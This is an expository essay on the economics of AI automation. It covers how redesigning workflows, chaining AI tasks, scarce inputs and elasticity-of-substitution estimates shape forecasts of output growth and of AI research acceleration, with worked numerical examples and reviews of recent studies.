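Suppose a firm issues energy certificates for houses in ten steps. It takes the booking, finds the building records, sends a reminder, visits the house, calculates the heat loss, compares the house with similar ones, drafts recommendations, approves the certificate, registers it and sends an invoice. The visit takes an assessor 100 minutes, including travel, and the approval takes 20. The other eight steps take office staff 30 minutes each, so each certificate takes six hours of work.

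AI then takes over the eight office steps at almost no cost. If nothing else changes, each certificate still needs two hours of an assessor's time.

The firm now redesigns the process so that owners film their rooms when they book, and AI takes the measurements from the film. An assessor checks the film and the draft certificate together in 20 minutes, and visits only the one house in five where the film leaves doubts. These visits add an average of 20 minutes per certificate. The next table shows output as a multiple of its initial level, with the same number of staff.

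| Stage | Staff time per certificate | Output if office staff cannot become assessors | Output if they all do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 360 minutes | 1 | 1 |
| AI does eight steps | 120 minutes | 1 | 3 |
| Redesigned process | 40 minutes | 3 | 9 |
| Redesigned process, with 100 times as much AI work | 40 minutes | 3 | 9 |

If nobody retrains, automating eight of the ten steps saves money but produces no additional certificates. The redesign triples output whether or not people retrain, even though assessors still inspect and approve every house. Part of the saving comes from owners doing some of the work unpaid. But the new process is as rigid as the old one, since more AI work does not increase its output (last row).

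### Giving AI a step that it does badly

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps. A firm has to complete every step to make a unit of output, so it works in fixed proportions. A person can do a step by hand, or write instructions for AI to attempt it and then check the result. If each attempt takes t minutes of the person's time and succeeds with probability q, the step takes on average 1/q attempts, or t/q minutes.

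Every time work passes from the machine back to a person, the firm pays for a check. It can save some checks by letting AI run several consecutive steps and checking only the final result, which Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain. The expected human time for a chain of n steps is

tₙ / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where tₙ is the time to instruct AI and check the last step. Adding a step to a chain saves a check but makes the whole chain more likely to fail.

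In one of their examples, a process has three steps:

| Step | Time by hand | Human time per AI attempt | Chance that AI succeeds | Expected time with AI and a separate check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

A manager who looked at each step separately would give the first two steps to a person and the third to AI, for a total time of 35.4. Having AI do all three in a chain takes only 15.6, even though AI fails at step 2 seven times out of ten and a person does that step in about half the time it takes with AI. Giving step 2 to a person would break the chain, and a person would then have to do the slow first step or a slow check of AI's work on it. Without step 1, the firm would have no reason to give step 2 to AI, because a chain of steps 2 and 3 takes 14.8, compared with 10.4 for doing them separately.

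This result assumes that a person can check the output of all three steps as quickly as the output of the last one, and that the check catches every earlier mistake. The chain would keep its advantage over the step-by-step arrangement even if the final check took twice as long. The second assumption matters more in work such as accounting, where an early error may not be visible in the finished report.

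The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. Demirer and colleagues give an example with two steps that suit AI fairly well and two that suit it badly. If the two kinds alternate, giving AI any run of steps saves no time, so people do all four by hand in 28 units of time. If the two suitable steps are consecutive, AI can do both with a single check, and the total falls to 24.2. A firm that can reorder its steps may therefore gain from AI that was useless to it before.

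Firms also benefit unevenly from improvements in AI. In a two-step example, the firm uses no AI until AI quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. It then gives AI the easy step, and at about 0.92 it chains both steps. The value of further improvements rises each time the firm reorganises and declines between reorganisations.

Over a longer period, firms can also change which tasks each job includes. Handing work from one employee to another takes time, because someone has to explain what they did and why. Giving one employee the whole job avoids this, but the firm then pays a highly skilled person's wage even for the simple work. Demirer and colleagues point out that professors wipe their own blackboards because fetching a lower-paid worker mid-lecture would cost more than it saved. AI can reduce both the skill a job needs and the time it takes to hand work over, so their model does not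 predict whether jobs will become broader or narrower.

The model covers merged checks and different orders of work, but it keeps the set of steps fixed. It therefore doesn't cover changes like the certificate firm's decision to stop visiting most houses.

### Where people already use AI

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on about 18,000 tasks from more than 850 occupations in O*NET. They used records of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude to identify the tasks that people already did with AI, which were about 13 per cent of the total. O*NET does not list tasks in the order people do them, so the researchers used a language model to arrange them. They also used 525 business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had documented the order of the tasks.

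Demirer and colleagues found that tasks done with AI came in runs averaging 1.45 tasks, longer than when they shuffled the tasks at random. In the documented processes, the average was 1.16, also more than chance would produce. Most runs were still only one task long. When they compared similar tasks in different occupations, people were 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to use AI for a task if they also used it for the one immediately before or after. Using AI for a task two places away made no clear difference.

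Among documented processes with the same share of steps suitable for AI, people used AI for fewer steps when the suitable ones were scattered than when they were next to each other. Across occupations, the effect was not statistically significant, perhaps because the order of the tasks was a language model's estimate.

These are associations, as Demirer and colleagues stress, and there are simpler explanations. Neighbouring tasks may be similar in ways the comparison misses, or a person who already has a chatbot open may use it for the next task too. The data also do not show whether anyone checked the output between two neighbouring tasks, which is what separates a chain from two ordinary uses of AI. The researchers think too little time has passed for redesigned jobs to appear in the data, so the evidence concerns how people fit AI into existing work.

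### More time for the remaining tasks

A firm can also gain from automation without changing the steps in its work, if its workers do the remaining steps better. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses an O-ring model, in which output depends on the qualities of all tasks multiplied together, and adds a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks. When a machine takes over some tasks, the worker can spend more time on each of the others. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay for the US think tank EIG, Gans gives the example of a lawyer who can take more care over strategy because they no longer have to review documents.

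In the earlier O-ring example, machines did nine of ten tasks perfectly and a person did the tenth at a quality of 0.95, so the product kept 95 per cent of its potential value. If the person now has ten times as long for that task and its quality rises to 0.99, the product keeps 99 per cent. The gain is small because quality cannot exceed 1. It could be much larger for a legal strategy or a building design, whose quality has no obvious upper limit. If quality grew with the square root of the time spent, ten times as much time would make the work 3.2 times as good. The worker would have no more time to gain from automation after that, because the other nine tasks are already automated.

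Gans and Goldfarb show that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of their job, because the tasks they keep become more valuable. They conclude that forecasts that add up the automation risk of each task will overstate how many people lose their jobs. They also find that a firm may need to automate several tasks at once for automation to be profitable.

*Workflows and Automation*, a working paper by Philip Trammell (2026), gives another reason for automating tasks together. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. An assessor who stops visiting houses may gradually get worse at judging films of them, so the firm might keep sending assessors out even when it does not need the visits. In Trammell's model, automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks therefore adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

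Firms can take a long time to make such connected changes. AT&T needed nearly a century to automate telephone switching because almost everything else the company did depended on how its operators worked.

### New procedures for old tasks

The only kind of redesign that Jones and Tonetti's forecasts of slow growth include is a new procedure for an existing task, such as the tractor replacing the ox and plough. Their model adds up what each procedure contributes to a task, and firms use only the cheapest one. Inventing a new procedure is therefore equivalent to making people or machines more productive at that task. In this model, the certificate firm's redesign makes its assessors three times as productive at inspecting and approving houses and leaves σ between tasks unchanged.

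Jones and Tonetti avoid adding tasks because having more tasks can reduce output when tasks are complements. Suppose a product needs one hour of work on each of ten tasks, in fixed proportions. If the product also needs an hour on an eleventh task, the same workers make 9 per cent less. In a CES function with σ = 2 and equal weights, where tasks are substitutes, spreading the same hours over eleven tasks instead of ten would raise output by 10 per cent, because variety itself then increases output.

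By the same arithmetic, the workers in the fixed-proportions example produce 11 per cent more if they can drop one of their ten tasks. A CES function with σ below one and a fixed list of tasks cannot represent this directly, because output falls to zero if any task goes undone. Economists have to model the change as a faster way of doing some broader task.

If firms had regularly found ways to save human time in the tasks people kept, human productivity in those tasks should have grown. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this growth averaged −0.1 per cent a year in US private business since 1950. Their figure also includes all productivity growth not specific to people or machines. Machine productivity grew at least 3 percentage points a year faster than human productivity. This suggests that redesigning work contributed little in the past unless it also handed work to machines.

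That evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate assumes that σ is below one. It also relies on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to establish which tasks businesses automated and when, a measurement Jones and Tonetti themselves call heroic. Finally, it counts a redesign as automation if the redesign lets a machine take over a task, which would include much of the reorganisation that Demirer and colleagues describe.

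### A higher elasticity or a single gain

Whether a redesign should count towards the elasticity σ depends on why the firm adopts it. Suppose the new certificate process needs four times as much AI work, because AI has to analyse the films, and the firm adopts it only after the price of AI work relative to wages has fallen to a hundredth of what it was. The firm then uses twelve times as much AI work per hour of an assessor's time, which implies a σ of about 0.54 over that range. The redesign counts towards σ because it is a response to the lower price. But if filming the rooms would have saved money at the old prices too, and nobody had thought of it, the gain is an ordinary improvement in productivity. Treating it as a response to cheap AI would make σ look higher than it is.

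In both cases, σ falls back to zero once the firm has adopted the new process, unless it finds further ways to save human time. If every tenfold increase in AI work halved the assessor's time, from 40 minutes to 20, then 10, then 5, σ would be one and output could grow without limit. If the time instead levelled off at 15 minutes, output could rise by at most another factor of 2.7.

Demirer and colleagues show how individual firms with a σ of zero can add up to an economy with a higher σ. Firms differ in how well they can use AI. When the labour needed to manage AI becomes cheaper, more firms find it worthwhile to use AI, so the mix of inputs in the whole economy changes even though no firm changes its own proportions. Under additional assumptions, the result is a CES function. But they assume that σ is below one, and the model is compatible with any value in that range, so we cannot use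 it to determine how high the ceiling is.

### Steps that are hard to remove

Some of the remaining work is outside the firm's control. If the law required an assessor to visit every house, the new certificate process would need 120 minutes of human time, the same as before the redesign. AI might shorten the inspection, but the assessor would still have to travel. Legislators could change the rule, and would have more reason to do so once complying with it accounted for most of the cost of a certificate.

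Customers may also want a person to do the work. Some owners would pay more to talk to an assessor who has walked through their home, and people who go to a concert want to see the musicians play. Removing the person in these cases changes the product. Such preferences can preserve jobs without limiting the rest of the economy, because factories can keep producing when musicians are scarce. In Restrepo's terms, such work would be supplementary.

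Automation can also create new work. If assessors had to spend another 20 minutes per certificate checking the eight automated steps for mistakes, human time would rise from 40 minutes to 60, and the redesign would double output instead of tripling it. The cases that AI leaves to people may also be unusually difficult. *The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, warns that a high success rate in routine cases does not show how much work the remaining ones take. If the houses that still need a visit are the largest ones, and each visit takes 200 minutes instead of the average 100, human time would also rise from 40 minutes to 60 per certificate.

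Validating ideas may become a bottleneck of this kind in scientific research. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, predicts a surge in AI-generated ideas and treats their validation as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

A laboratory can produce more even as its backlog of untested ideas grows. Suppose it used to have ten ideas a year and tested all of them, and now has fifty and tests the ten that look best. Its backlog grows by forty ideas a year, but it will probably discover more with the same number of experiments. If AI can help pick out the promising ideas, it partly replaces scarce laboratory time.

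## Scarce inputs that AI could help to produce

The fourth premise of the supply-chain argument is that the supply of non-automated work cannot grow quickly. The disaster studies could safely make a similar assumption. After the 2011 earthquake, American plants had to wait for Japanese parts because nobody could set up another source within a few months. But automation takes years, and in that time firms can train workers, build power stations and develop machines for the tasks that still need people, all of which AI can help with.

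Suppose a heat-pump firm needs paperwork and fitting in fixed proportions, and AI makes paperwork unlimited. Output then grows at the same rate as fitting. If fitting grows by 3 per cent a year, the firm installs 34 per cent more pumps after ten years. If it grows by 30 per cent a year, the firm installs almost fourteen times as many. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is zero in both cases. A low σ ties output to the scarce input, but it does not determine how fast that input grows.

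Redesigning the work so that each pump needs less fitting has the same effect as adding fitters.

### Three classes of scarce input

Scarce inputs fall into three classes, according to what could increase their supply.

| Class | Examples | What increases the supply | Output, if the input is essential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulable | Chips, power stations, robots | Investment | Grows as fast as the stock |
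| Not yet automated | Fitting pumps, inspecting houses | More workers at first, machines later | Grows slowly, then as fast as the machines' work |
| Lastingly fixed | Land, some minerals, work that customers value because a person does it | Nothing, or very little | Grows only as fast as firms learn to use less of it |

An input that can be accumulated may still be scarce for years, because a chip factory or a power station takes a long time to build. The supply of work that machines have only begun to do can also look fixed for a while. Suppose people do 99 per cent of all fitting and robots do 1 per cent, and the number of fitters stays the same while the amount robots do doubles every year.

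| Year | Robots' share of fitting | Output | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 | |
| 3 | 7% | 1.07 | 4% |
| 5 | 24% | 1.31 | 14% |
| 7 | 56% | 2.27 | 39% |
| 10 | 91% | 11.2 | 84% |

A forecaster who treated the supply of fitting as fixed would be nearly right for the first three years but wrong by a factor of eleven by the tenth. In practice, another input, such as copper pipe, would probably run short before then, and output would grow only as fast as the supply of that input.

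### Why scarcity attracts automation

The high cost of a scarce complement attracts research, as it did with energy in the 1970s. It can also make previously unprofitable machines worth buying. Suppose customers pay $2,000 to have a pump installed, of which $800 pays for 20 hours of fitting at $40 an hour and $1,200 pays for office work. AI then does the office work for almost nothing. The number of fitters hasn't changed, so firms cannot install more pumps, and customers will still pay $2,000 each for the same number. Firms compete for fitters until their pay reaches nearly $100 an hour, which takes up almost all of the $2,000. A robot that does the fitting for $70 an hour would not have sold when fitters earned $40, but now it does.

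If office work could easily replace fitting, fitters would not become so expensive, and there would be less reason to build the robot. Complementarity therefore creates both the bottleneck and the reward for removing it. The reward does not guarantee that anyone will build the robot. If the scarce input were land, the higher price would go to the landowners.

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, work out when this process continues until machines do everything. In their model, machines learn a task from data, and data accumulate whenever anyone performs the task, whether a person or a machine. With D as the data on a task, the productivity of capital in that task is proportional to

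D^η

where η is between 0 and 1, so additional data help less and less. Firms give each task to whichever of capital and labour is cheaper. If data from one task are of no use for another, the share of tasks that machines do approaches 100 per cent whenever

σ ≤ 1/η

Because η is below one, 1/η is above one, and the condition always holds when tasks are complements.

To see why, suppose that automation stopped at some point and people kept the remaining tasks for ever. More data would make machines better at the tasks they already did, and by Baumol's effect the price of capital relative to labour would fall towards zero. People would also keep producing data on their own tasks, so machines would become steadily more productive at those too. Eventually a machine would be cheaper than a person at one of these tasks, which contradicts the assumption that automation had stopped.

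Automation can stop before it reaches every task only if tasks are very good substitutes for one another. With η at 0.2, the elasticity of substitution σ would have to be above 5. In that case, capital flows to the tasks that machines already do well, those tasks produce even more data, and people can keep doing some of the other tasks permanently.

The last tasks take a very long time to automate if the stock of capital is fixed. The share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks in proportion to time raised to the power −η/(1 − η). With η at 0.2, that exponent is −0.25, so the share halves each time the total elapsed time grows sixteenfold. If people still did 10 per cent of tasks after ten years, they would still do 5 per cent after 160 years. If households instead save and invest, capital and data reinforce each other, and in a simplified version of the model where all tasks are alike,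 output becomes infinite at a finite date.

These results apply only to work that machines can learn. Farboodi and colleagues assume that enough data will make machines arbitrarily productive at any task, which excludes permanently fixed inputs. They also assume that work leaves usable data behind, but a firm that never films its fitters installing pumps gets no training data from that work. They note that for tasks AI cannot yet do at all, AI companies pay professionals to produce training data separately.

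### Bottleneck and supplementary work

Restrepo defines work as a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless either the amount of that work or its marginal value (what one more unit would add to output) also grows without limit. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay bounded. His possible examples of bottlenecks include producing energy, feeding and sheltering people, logistics and science. His examples of supplementary work include the arts, hospitality, design and customer support.

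This definition is broader than the usual meaning of "bottleneck". Every input in a CES function meets it, even when σ is above one and output has no ceiling, because the marginal value of a fixed input keeps rising as output grows. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would give up for more of it. For example, a society might want more live concerts as it becomes richer, but only up to some price.

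Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually be able to do every kind of work at some finite cost in computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. If only people did a certain kind of bottleneck work, its value would then rise without limit, while the computing needed to replace them would not. The economy would therefore automate it at some point. If all work is a bottleneck, output ends up as

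Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is output per unit of computing. People and computers now add to each other instead of limiting each other. When Q equals H, doubling Q raises output by 50 per cent. When Q is a hundred times H, doubling it raises output by 99 per cent, so output grows almost exactly as fast as computing power.

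In a published comment, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that other scarce inputs, such as rare earth minerals, could still limit growth. To get Restrepo's result, AI would have to reduce the need for materials, space and energy as well as for labour. Restrepo acknowledges that part of his argument fails if the economy depends on other finite resources, but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. This is easier to believe for energy, which comes from power stations, than for land. Minerals lie somewhere in between. The Indian factories switched readily between groups of materials over seven years, which suggests that a shortage of one mineral need not limit production for long.

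The comment also expresses doubt that computing power could replace athletes, because people watch sport for the human struggle. Thompson and colleagues do not consider this a serious problem for growth. They argue that AI only has to do a set of tasks large enough for output to keep growing when those tasks expand.

The outcome is less clear for physical work that is extremely difficult for machines. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds such work to Restrepo's framework. Moravec's paradox is the observation that movement and perception, which are easy for people, are often harder for machines than mathematics or logic. In one example, replacing an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computing as replacing an hour of mental work. If computing power grows by 22 per cent a year, machines can take over the mental work after about 11 years and the physical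 work after about 92.

If the cost of automating an essential physical task were infinite, people would always do it, and their work would permanently limit output if σ were below one. Bara's example instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, in which output keeps growing at half the rate of computing power. For the first 92 years, an observer could not tell from who does the task whether it would never be automated or had just not been automated yet.

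### How fast computing capacity is growing

The growth of chips and data centres is much easier to measure than the growth of robots' skills. According to Epoch AI, the total computing capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. Agent capacity grew because there were more chips and because they were used better, so that each unit of computing capacity could run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

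Any activity that needed chips in fixed proportions, and had plenty of everything else, could therefore have grown 2.6-fold that year. In Bara's example, this growth rate would shorten the wait for automated physical work from 92 years to about 19.

Computing capacity is unlikely to grow that fast for 19 years. AI already uses tens of gigawatts of power, about as much as New York State. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of the year. To sustain that spending, the companies would need to borrow, raise money from investors or increase their revenue.

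AI could supply some of that revenue. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which companies earn more money from better AI, spend it on chips, and use the chips to improve AI further. They think this loop is already visible within AI companies, even without much effect on GDP.

However, better chips may become harder to design. Thompson and colleagues cite figures showing that microprocessor performance per dollar rose by 48 per cent a year between 1994 and 2004 but only 8 per cent a year between 2008 and 2013. Specialised chips have kept improving for longer but should meet the same physical limits, according to the comment. Without better chips or algorithms, more computing would cost proportionally more. Computing can be accumulated, but an economy that depends on it still depends on power, finance and engineering.

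### Speed limits on AI research

Abundant AI researchers might speed up AI progress only a little, because their experiments would still need scarce computing power. But this bottleneck might loosen even if the number of chips does not grow.

Davidson's 2025 note for Forethought expresses this concern with the CES function. Output here is the speed of AI software progress relative to today, and the inputs are thinking and computing, each with a weight of one half. If thinking is unlimited and computing is fixed, the maximum speed is 2^(−1/ρ), where ρ is the substitution parameter. The next table gives Davidson's speed limits. The values of σ and the speeds with a thousand times as much thinking are additions to his figures.

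| ρ | σ | Speed with 1,000 times as much thinking | Speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | None |

With Atalay's value for purchased inputs, σ = 0.1, the speed limit would be 1.08. Even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would then speed up AI progress by only 8 per cent, which is hard to believe.

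The estimates of ρ that Davidson had heard from economists, mostly for labour and capital, ranged from −1.2 to −0.15. He considers a speed limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. With abundant thinking, a lab could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale, stop unpromising ones early and improve every part of its software, while a washing-machine factory has far less room for such improvements.

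This range is Davidson's judgement, based on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers. Direct evidence is scarce, and Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's attempt to estimate this elasticity inconclusive.

Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments rather than computing. If better algorithms halve the computing that an AI system of a given ability needs, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such systems with the same chips.

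Suppose thinking is unlimited, experiments are essential, and a lab's present rate of experiments doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in 12 months. Once efficiency has doubled, the lab can run experiments twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many experiments as the last, because good ideas are getting harder to find, the second doubling takes 9 months and the third less than 7. If each takes three times as many, the second takes 18 months and the third 27. Even with σ at zero, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly ideas get harder to find.

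A sceptic could reply that only large experiments matter, because some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones. If each test must use, say, 1 per cent of a lab's computing power, the lab can run at most a hundred at once. Better algorithms make each test more powerful, but they also make the best models more powerful, so the number of tests the lab can run near the frontier stays the same.

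Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. He also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

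This is good evidence against fixed proportions but weaker evidence against milder complementarity, because the number of researchers grew a lot in those years and may have made up for the missing experiments. Small experiments could also miss part of what makes an idea valuable. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of 1.5 a year in small models and 2.5 a year in the largest.

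Davidson concludes that a shortage of computing power probably would not hold back the early stages of an acceleration but could well do so later. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that, in less than a year, better software alone could have the same effect as using 100,000 times as much computing power for training.

### Getting more from each experiment

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how much computing a good choice of experiments saves. It used eight open-ended AI research problems, such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models. An AI system or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every attempt. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip. At least two of the 24 experts worked on each problem, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

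The best AI system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The model typically needed 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took an expert 23. For a lab with similar experiments, switching from the best experts to Opus 5.5 would be equivalent to a little less than a year's growth in chips at the recent rate.

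This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of the final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration. AI systems' speed at reaching an expert's result is therefore improving much faster than their ability to surpass it.

The study also tested whether more thinking can replace computing. An older model, Opus 5.0, had to keep thinking between experiments instead of sitting idle. It became 1.38 times as efficient with computing, but the total cost rose by 53 per cent. The confidence interval for the efficiency ratio runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. In these runs the model often predicted the results of an experiment and decided beforehand what would make it stop.

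AI systems are also getting better at such predictions, and an experiment is unnecessary if its result can be predicted reliably. These systems have closed about half the gap between the error from guessing that a score will equal the previous one and the smallest error that random variation allows.

The problems were easier to work on than much frontier research because every experiment fitted on one chip and a clear score showed within minutes whether an idea had worked. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the human standard. However, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts had had access to the score. The study did not test how well AI systems choose which problems to work on. None of the 540 AI solutions that the researchers classified contained a truly new component, but neither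 did any of the human solutions.

These savings affect whether AI research could speed up without more chips or people. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it could if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Reports from AI engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point so far, though the figure has been rising.

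Jaffe and Sherburn add the computing savings they measured to this calculation. If AI does all the research, progress sustains itself for most plausible values of the return to better researchers. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only for values in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take up more than about 30 per cent of spending.

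## Estimates of substitution between AI and human work

Three of the main models of AI and economic growth use an elasticity of substitution, σ, between 0.3 and 0.6, based on estimates of how well capital replaces labour or how well one task replaces another. If they used supply-chain estimates instead, the differences between tasks and intermediate inputs such as car parts would be enough to undermine their forecasts. A few recent studies try to measure how well computing, software or AI chips substitute for people, and their estimates range from about zero to 2.6.

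### Where growth models get their values

In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a set of slides from January 2026, Jones and Tonetti put the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.5. They lowered it to 0.3 in a preliminary version of the full paper in March. For the elasticity between capital and labour, the March paper cites a review in which Gechert and colleagues argue for an average of 0.3, along with newer estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. In both versions, Jones and Tonetti treat estimates of the capital-labour elasticity as an upper bound on σ, because these also include the effect of firms handing borderline tasks to machines when wages rise.

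Even a little of this reassignment makes a large difference to the measured elasticity. Suppose σ between tasks is 0.3, labour accounts for 65 per cent of costs and capital for 35 per cent, and wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines. If the list of automated tasks stays the same, firms will use about 3 per cent more capital per worker. If they also automate tasks that occupied 1 per cent of their workers, capital per worker rises by nearly 6 per cent, and an economist would measure a capital–labour elasticity of about 0.6. The value of σ inferred from the capital–labour elasticity therefore depends heavily on the gap between the two and on which estimate is used. If the capital–labour elasticity averages 0.3, σ should be below Jones and Tonetti's new value, but if it averages 0.7, σ could be twice that value.

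Jones and Tonetti's growth accounts provide a rough check on the value of σ. At σ = 0.75, the accounts imply that people's productivity in the tasks they kept, together with all general technical progress, has fallen by at least 4.3 per cent a year since 1950. At that rate it would halve every sixteen years, which is hard to believe. The implied fall is at least 0.9 per cent a year at σ = 0.5 and 0.1 per cent at σ = 0.3. So σ must be low if businesses automated tasks as quickly as Jones and Tonetti think. But their estimate of that pace comes from a language model's reading of economic history. If the true pace was half as fast, σ = 0.75 would imply a fall of only about 0.9 per cent a year, similar to the fall that σ = 0.5 implies at their estimated pace.

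The change from 0.5 to 0.3 also altered their main historical result, which is how much of actual productivity growth the economy would have lost without further automation after 1950. The figure was 134 per cent in the January slides, meaning that productivity would have fallen, and 87 per cent in March.

Epoch AI's model *GATE* sets the substitution parameter ρ at −0.65 by default, which corresponds to a σ of about 0.6. Its appendix bases this value on a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, who estimated the long-run elasticity of substitution between capital and labour for the whole economy at 0.45 to 0.87. That range corresponds to ρ between −1.22 and −0.15, and the default is roughly halfway between the two. The appendix considers values of ρ from −5 to −0.2, or σ from 0.17 to 0.83. *GATE* assumes that tasks are always complements, never substitutes, so the upper limit for ρ is below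 zero.

*GATE* uses the capital–labour figure directly as the elasticity between tasks, but Jones and Tonetti would treat it as an upper bound. If automated work makes up 34 per cent of cost, as in the earlier examples, output can rise to at most 1.9 times its initial level with *GATE*'s default elasticity and 1.2 times with Jones and Tonetti's 0.3. Across the range of elasticities in the appendix, this limit runs from 1.1 to 8 times the initial level. The two models rely on the same kind of evidence, and much of the difference between them comes from which literature review the modellers used.

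In *Tasks at work*, Acemoglu and colleagues set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, a value the economist Anders Humlum estimated from data on Danish manufacturers. Of the three sources, this is the closest to what a forecaster needs, because Humlum's estimate is for tasks rather than for capital and labour as a whole. But the data cover one sector of one small country, from before AI could do much office work.

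Acemoglu and colleagues add 0.1 for competition between people and machines over borderline tasks, which brings the elasticity between capital and labour to 0.6. If the 0.1 is right, the upper bound is close to σ. But they chose it to make the total match an existing estimate for capital and labour, so it is not independent evidence of the gap between the two.

Their results also show that the elasticity between groups of workers can be two to four times σ, the elasticity between tasks. With σ at 0.5, they estimate an average elasticity of 2 between college graduates and people with postgraduate degrees, who compete for many of the same tasks, and 0.95 between college graduates and people who did not finish high school. Using the elasticity between groups of workers as the elasticity between tasks, as Barnett did for remote work, could therefore overestimate σ by the same factor.

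### When capital and labour are a poor guide to tasks

The upper-bound argument assumes that people and machines are perfect substitutes within any one task. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) explain what happens without that assumption in *Is Software Eating the World?*, a preliminary draft for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their example is a firm that makes a video of people dancing, which needs both the dancing and the code that turns it into something to broadcast. One elasticity describes how well software can replace programmers in writing the code. Another, which creates bottlenecks, describes how well more code can make up for less dancing. An economist who sees only the firm's total capital and labour can estimate some combination of the two elasticities, but cannot separate them.

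With two tasks, the elasticity between capital and labour is a weighted average of the elasticities within and between tasks, as in the example of the accountants and bricklayers. Suppose each task accounts for half of total cost, and machines make up 60 per cent of the cost of one task and 20 per cent of the cost of the other. Substitution between the tasks then has a weight of one-sixth. Suppose also that people and machines are hard to substitute within each task, with an elasticity of 0.2, because a fitter needs one drill and has no use for a second. If the elasticity between the tasks, σ, is 2, the elasticity between capital and labour is 0.5, so it is not an upper bound on σ. If both tasks used people and machines in the same mix, the weight would be zero, and data on capital and labour would contain no information about σ.

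Defining tasks more narrowly can make it more accurate to assume that each task is done by either a person or a machine. In an example from Bontadini and colleagues, a lecture with slides needs both, but projecting the slides needs only the machine and giving students feedback needs only the person. However, narrow tasks are also harder to substitute for one another. Holding a drill in place and turning the bit are needed in fixed proportions, even if broader tasks such as fitting and paperwork are not. A value of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is therefore hard to interpret unless the modeller specifies how broadly tasks are defined.

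Capital–labour estimates are a better guide than supply-chain studies in two respects. They describe what firms do when machines become cheaper relative to people, and many cover periods long enough for firms to reorganise. But they mostly concern buildings, vehicles and factory equipment, few of which could do work similar to an accountant's.

### Computers, software and AI chips

Bontadini and colleagues also estimated elasticities for the kinds of capital closest to AI. They used data on nine broad industries in the United States and eleven European countries, and compared changes in prices with changes in each input's share of cost, averaged over 1998–2007 and 2011–2019. They excluded the information industry so that software companies would not drive the results.

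With only two inputs, the elasticity of substitution is 0.54 between all capital and labour, 0.82 between information and communications technology (ICT) and everything else, and 0.39 between software and everything else. A second calculation divides inputs into ICT, other physical capital, other intangible capital (such as a firm's investment in its organisation) and labour. With more than two inputs, the elasticity for a pair depends on which price changes. When ICT becomes 10 per cent cheaper, firms use about 6 per cent more of it per hour of labour, an elasticity of 0.59. Almost all of that comes from buying more ICT, since firms need only about 0.2 per cent less labour for the same output. When wages change instead, the elasticity for the same pair is 0.39. All twelve elasticities among these four inputs are below one, and the highest is 0.89.

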